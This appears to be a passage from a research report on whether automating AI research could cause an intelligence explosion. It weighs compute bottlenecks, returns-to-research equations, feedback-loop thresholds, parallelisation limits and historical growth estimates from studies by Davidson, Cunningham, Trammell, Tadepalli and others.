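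Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this pattern to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which is well below that of the very largest, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by training models on more data relative to their size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could explain.

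Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from using more chips. A recent kind of transformer seems to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because developers keep training larger models, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who assumes that past progress in algorithms will continue on a fixed stock of chips could therefore overestimate how fast AI will improve.

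Small experiments can also mislead researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and little into more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Other researchers found that the earlier advice was wrong partly because the models tested were too small.

Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated from small experiments to vastly larger training runs. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they left out the reinforcement learning methods that have driven much recent progress. The two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers varied the gap between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% in either direction.

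Gundlach and colleagues' method also partly supports the opposite view. They trained models of several sizes and could see the transformer's advantage growing without building a large model. Researchers could therefore spot some ideas that help more at larger scales by comparing trends across sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer worked. Finding the next such idea among thousands of candidates would be harder, especially if it made small models worse.

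### Whether factory estimates apply to AI

Davidson accepts that compute could limit AI research but thinks the manufacturing estimates exaggerate the problem. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Most of them also measure short-run effects. Over longer periods, companies find methods that make better use of whichever input is abundant, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

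This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 5.7, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher. The elasticity could also be lower when labour is extremely abundant. A quick reorganisation would help only if there are research methods that need little compute, and whether such methods exist is the point in dispute.

Factory data also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. Unlimited labour gives about the same speed-up when ρ is −0.4, so they evidently expected talent to matter more than the manufacturing estimate allows. The survey is weak evidence, though, because it collected only eight guesses.

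Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible. He lists ways abundant AI labour could get more from the same chips, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making every part of the software more efficient. Developers could also improve AI without large experiments, for example by writing better software around existing models. He argues that compute would limit progress only if it limited all these approaches. These savings are plausible, but nobody has measured their total size.

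### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model needs half as much compute for the same performance, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments then grows along with research labour, so each improvement raises the limit that compute places on research.

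This reply works if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same ability, but Whitfill and Wu, and Chan and colleagues, point out that it fails if experiments have to keep up with the best models. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for training its main model and another 100 for experiments, each of which needs 1% as much compute as the main model. It can run 100 experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same experiment needs only half a unit. But the company can also train a better main model with its 100 units, and an experiment at 1% of that scale needs a full unit again, so the company can still run only 100 experiments.

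The company could avoid this by temporarily pausing work on making its main model more capable. That would free up compute for more experiments, which could find ways to make its AI researchers need less compute to run. With many more AI researchers, it could return to building more capable models. This might work, but only if the additional AI researchers can later make up for the shortage of experiments on more capable models.

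Davidson also doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. He argues that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments now than ten years ago, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. One commenter replied that each company's budget for experiments may have grown along with its training runs. If both grow 100-fold, a company can still afford 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its main run. The spending figures for 2024 are consistent with this, but there are no comparable figures for earlier years.

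### What past growth in compute implies

Another commenter used the history of AI to argue against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of around 100 million, while research labour has grown by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If neither could replace the other, compute should have become so plentiful relative to labour that adding more was nearly worthless.

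Suppose the constant-elasticity function holds with ρ = −0.4, and companies split their research budgets equally between labour and compute in 2012. Compute has since grown 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as labour, so companies that minimised their costs would now spend only 1% to 2.5% of their research budgets on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that they actually spend about two-thirds.

This is strong evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and compute in general. Davidson agreed and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. But he pointed out that the argument is much weaker for near-frontier experiments. Their number has not grown by many orders of magnitude, because the main models have grown too. Companies may need more and more compute just to run the same number of useful experiments.

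The same commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median researcher. That company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a surprising coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level OpenAI has reached.

Davidson thinks this may be the best argument against a low ceiling based on near-frontier experiments, but he doesn't consider it decisive. The coincidence is also less surprising than it seems, because companies choose how much to spend on researchers and chips. If chips were already so scarce that extra researchers were useless, a company would hire fewer people and buy more chips. So both should be valuable today, even if a thousandfold increase in only one would achieve little.

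In his Forethought article, Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which Davidson co-wrote, still calls the evidence on compute mixed.

### Experiments on research itself

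Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the existing data won't do much to resolve the disagreement, and that controlled experiments are the best way to make progress. Forecasters have often used the number of published papers to measure research effort, but ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on image recognition research. Data on a single company have a similar problem, because its researchers also use ideas from universities and competitors.

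Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment:

- Researchers receive different amounts of compute at random, and the organisers measure how many useful improvements each of them finds. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, compute is less of a bottleneck.
- Researchers test new algorithms on models of increasing size to see whether the ones that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
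- Researchers change the algorithm and the training data separately to find out how much past progress came from better data.

Assigning compute budgets to researchers at random would solve a problem in Whitfill and Wu's study. Companies with better ideas may hire more people and buy more chips, so it is hard to tell what caused their progress. With random assignment, the quality of a researcher's ideas can't affect their budget.

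An experiment of this kind would still cover a limited range of compute per researcher. A company might give some researchers ten times as much compute as others, but full automation could multiply its research labour by a thousand or more. Using AI agents as the researchers would allow a much wider range, since a company can run ten or ten thousand of them on the same problem. The results would apply only to agents of that ability, so the company would have to repeat the experiment as agents improved.

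The other obstacle is compute. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run. Few organisations have that much, and most of those that do are AI developers.

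## Feedback models in which one number decides between explosion and slowdown

When AI can do AI research, better AI leads to better research, which leads to better AI. In 1965, I. J. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is more than 22% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the feedback loop runs short of something else it needs.

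### Returns to research

Most recent models of the loop build on an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If R is research effort,

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ sets the scale. As in the time-horizon forecast tied to computing power, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

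g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If effort stays constant, growth slows down as A rises. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When effort grows at a steady rate, g settles at the level where the two effects cancel, so that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/β

This ratio is called the returns to research, or r. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

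Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with B = λ − β. B is positive if r is above 1, zero if r is exactly 1 and negative if r is below 1.

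The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months.

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years | none occurs |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years | none occurs |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | none occurs |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 10 months |

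Growth explodes if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. But growth that slows down can still be fast at first. With r at 0.8, algorithms become a thousand times as efficient in about six years, although each doubling takes longer than the last. A forecast of the next few years therefore depends as much on the initial speed as on r.

### The loop through capability

That calculation assumes AI has already taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself before then. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms.

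Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let c be the resulting percentage rise in capability, and let e be the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in capability. Effort then rises by e·c percent, which speeds up progress by λ·e·c percent. The change in A also affects progress directly, by 1 − β percent. Progress must speed up by more than 1% in total for the growth rate to rise, so

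λ·e·c + 1 − β > 1

Rearranging gives (λ/β)·e·c > 1. In words, acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff numbers and computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat each extra point as the same proportional gain. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

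They have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be. The required response is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15% more effort per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual response is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, in a survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.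 Reaching that threshold would have taken a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates. Speeding up engineering by a given factor also raises total research effort by less than that factor, because research needs more than engineers' time. Correcting for either would put the loop further below the threshold.

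### How uncertain the three factors are

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Among the other estimates they list, Gundlach and colleagues put progress in pretraining at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts progress in the whole process of building a model at tenfold a year.

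The table shows what happens if only this rate changes. The last two columns give the product of the three factors, which must exceed 1.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Required rise in effort per index point | Product with a fourfold speed-up | Product with a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
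| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

AI progress would already be accelerating by itself if Ho's rate and the engineers' own figure were both right, but it would not be at any of these rates if the speed-up were twofold, the highest median for the value of work in METR's survey.

Growth in research effort is also uncertain. It should be an average of the growth in staff, experiment compute and the chips that run AI researchers, weighted by each one's share of spending, but the companies don't publish those shares. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this use of compute because they think spending on it is still small. If total effort is more than tripling each year and algorithms are not improving any faster, the returns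 to research are below 1.

The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. It applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm has the same effect as a larger training run. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. In the extreme case, capability on a fixed stock of chips would stop rising once algorithms made full use of the chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected more chips every year. If the number of chips were fixed, AI researchers could look for algorithms that do more with small runs.

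Older data give another estimate of how effort responds to capability. They suggest that a gain of one index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the effect to reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but if it is as low as Cunningham and colleagues suppose, the loop is well below the threshold.

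### Why the loop may be strengthening

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest index points may have added more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the response has probably risen, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also take OpenAI's growing use of AI for coding as a sign that AI's value in research has increased dramatically. They conclude that the condition probably isn't met now but may be soon.

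In an experiment by METR, by contrast, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns fell much more slowly for spending on human labour, which cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result came from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that their contribution may run out once the easy improvements are gone.

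Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. If AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process, Amdahl's law limits the total gain, and progress slows once those parts require almost no resources. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

An acceleration could also be limited to AI research and similar work. Work in programming and mathematics is easy to check, so AI could improve very quickly at both while improving slowly in the rest of the economy. By the definition used here, that would count as a takeoff in ability well before one in economic growth.

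### Loops through hardware and the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more explosive result by including feedback outside software. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which in turn help software researchers. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research.

Several feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. If only software improves, each 1% improvement speeds up software progress by only 0.6%, so growth slows. If both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. With more sectors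 and unequal effects, economists calculate the combined strength as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, and the threshold is still 1.

In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This result is consistent with the estimate of 0.56, which describes the loop with today's partly automated research. The six years are counted from the full automation of software research, and the simulation doesn't forecast when that will happen.

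They also report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The laboratory and economy models support this reasoning, since a human bottleneck matters less as machines take over more of the remaining work. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, automating tasks at the historical rate was too slow to cause an explosion this century, so the claim depends on AI automating tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

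The wider loops are also slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being able to sustain accelerating progress by itself, the chip technology loop about 65% and the chip production loop about 80%. These are subjective estimates. If they are roughly right, the chip production loop is the most likely to keep accelerating, but it has to wait for new factories.

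### Steps that have to happen in order

In Jones's equation, more researchers always speed up progress. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot hold without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they had learned.

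AI research has similar steps. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. A million AI researchers also need enough separate, useful tasks to keep them all busy, and some way to learn from one another's results.

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI and also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, adds a ceiling to the model. At any moment, the tools for dividing and combining research limit how much effort a project can use. What happens after automation depends on how fast those tools improve:

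- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If they improve more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their code and results. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling, perhaps by a lot, but not to remove it. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but its timing is hard to forecast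 because nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling would rise.

Ord (2026) also points out, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that the equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to build one AI system before it can help build the next. In the earlier example based on Roodman's model, each input to the economy grew from 1 unit to 2, 6 and 42, and the next value would be 1,806. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the amount is finite after any number of generations, so there is never a singularity if each generation takes the same time.

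Progress reaches infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation falls towards zero quickly enough. Halving it with each generation is quick enough. But if the generations take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the time per generation arbitrarily close to zero. In response to a similar worry, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms could make training runs shorter and shorter. Shorter runs could keep progress accelerating for a while, but this doesn't show that a run could take almost no time.

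A takeoff can be fast without reaching a singularity. If each generation took a month and followed the example above, the inputs would grow more than three million-fold in five months. The gains per generation are invented, but the example shows that a minimum generation time is a weak argument for a slow takeoff unless that minimum is long.

### Efficiency and capability

The models so far treat having more AI researchers as largely interchangeable with having better ones. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI separates the two in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

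If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but the tasks people still do limit progress. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. However many tasks AI learns to do, total effort cannot exceed that of 1,100 researchers, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

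Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which must be above 1. For efficiency, he divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year) by that of staff at leading AI companies (0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year), which gives 1.07.

Estimating the return for capability takes more steps. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. As people concentrate on what remains, the limit they place on research rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, this gives a return of 3.45.

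That figure is uncertain because the 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4. He also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than it, but METR found that models succeed at some tasks of a given length and fail at others.

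When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of simulations, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% reflects the spread of weak data fed into a model that leaves out experiment compute and any AI with better research judgement than people, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and its growth rate was the largest source of uncertainty. One estimate, based on the prices of running openly available models, is that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which includes only improvements that help models of every size, is about 9% a year. Used alone, the first estimate would give a return of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1.

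### The trends inside the causal models

All these models explain why progress would speed up or slow down, but their equations allow either outcome. Forecasters decide which outcome to predict by estimating the returns to research, usually by dividing one historical growth rate by another. Trammell says that in the conventional model, past growth rates show whether the loop would explode.

The answer depends on the history they choose. Tadepalli collects these estimates from earlier studies and adds his own:

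| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The feedback loop leads to an explosion if AI research continues as language model research did between about 2012 and 2023, and dies out if it continues as computer chess research did. Language models are the more relevant precedent, but the data are noisy, and forecasters still have to decide what counts as progress.

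Forethought's choice of a doubling time for software efficiency shows how much such decisions matter. Training efficiency for language models had doubled about every eight months, but that figure left out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running models had halved about every four months, but that figure included the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought used the midpoint, six months. Using six months instead of eight raises the estimated returns to research by a third, which could be enough to turn a forecast of slowdown into one of explosion.

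The method also assumes the past ratio will hold under very different conditions. Nearly all the data come from a period when people did most of the research. Even at the leading AI companies, staff has only roughly doubled or tripled each year since late 2022. The forecasts apply the same ratio to a company that suddenly has thousands or millions of times as many researchers. If algorithmic progress depended partly on growing supplies of chips, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the ratio would be too high for a company whose supply of chips was fixed.

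Past data can rule out an explosion more easily than they can establish one. In Trammell's model, the feedback loop cannot explode on fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the outcome still depends on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time.

More years of the same data may not settle the matter. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the returns to research only while both rates are roughly steady. Once AI does a large part of the research, effort will stop growing steadily and staff counts will no longer measure it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish what they spend on people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and to measure directly how much more research each new model makes possible.
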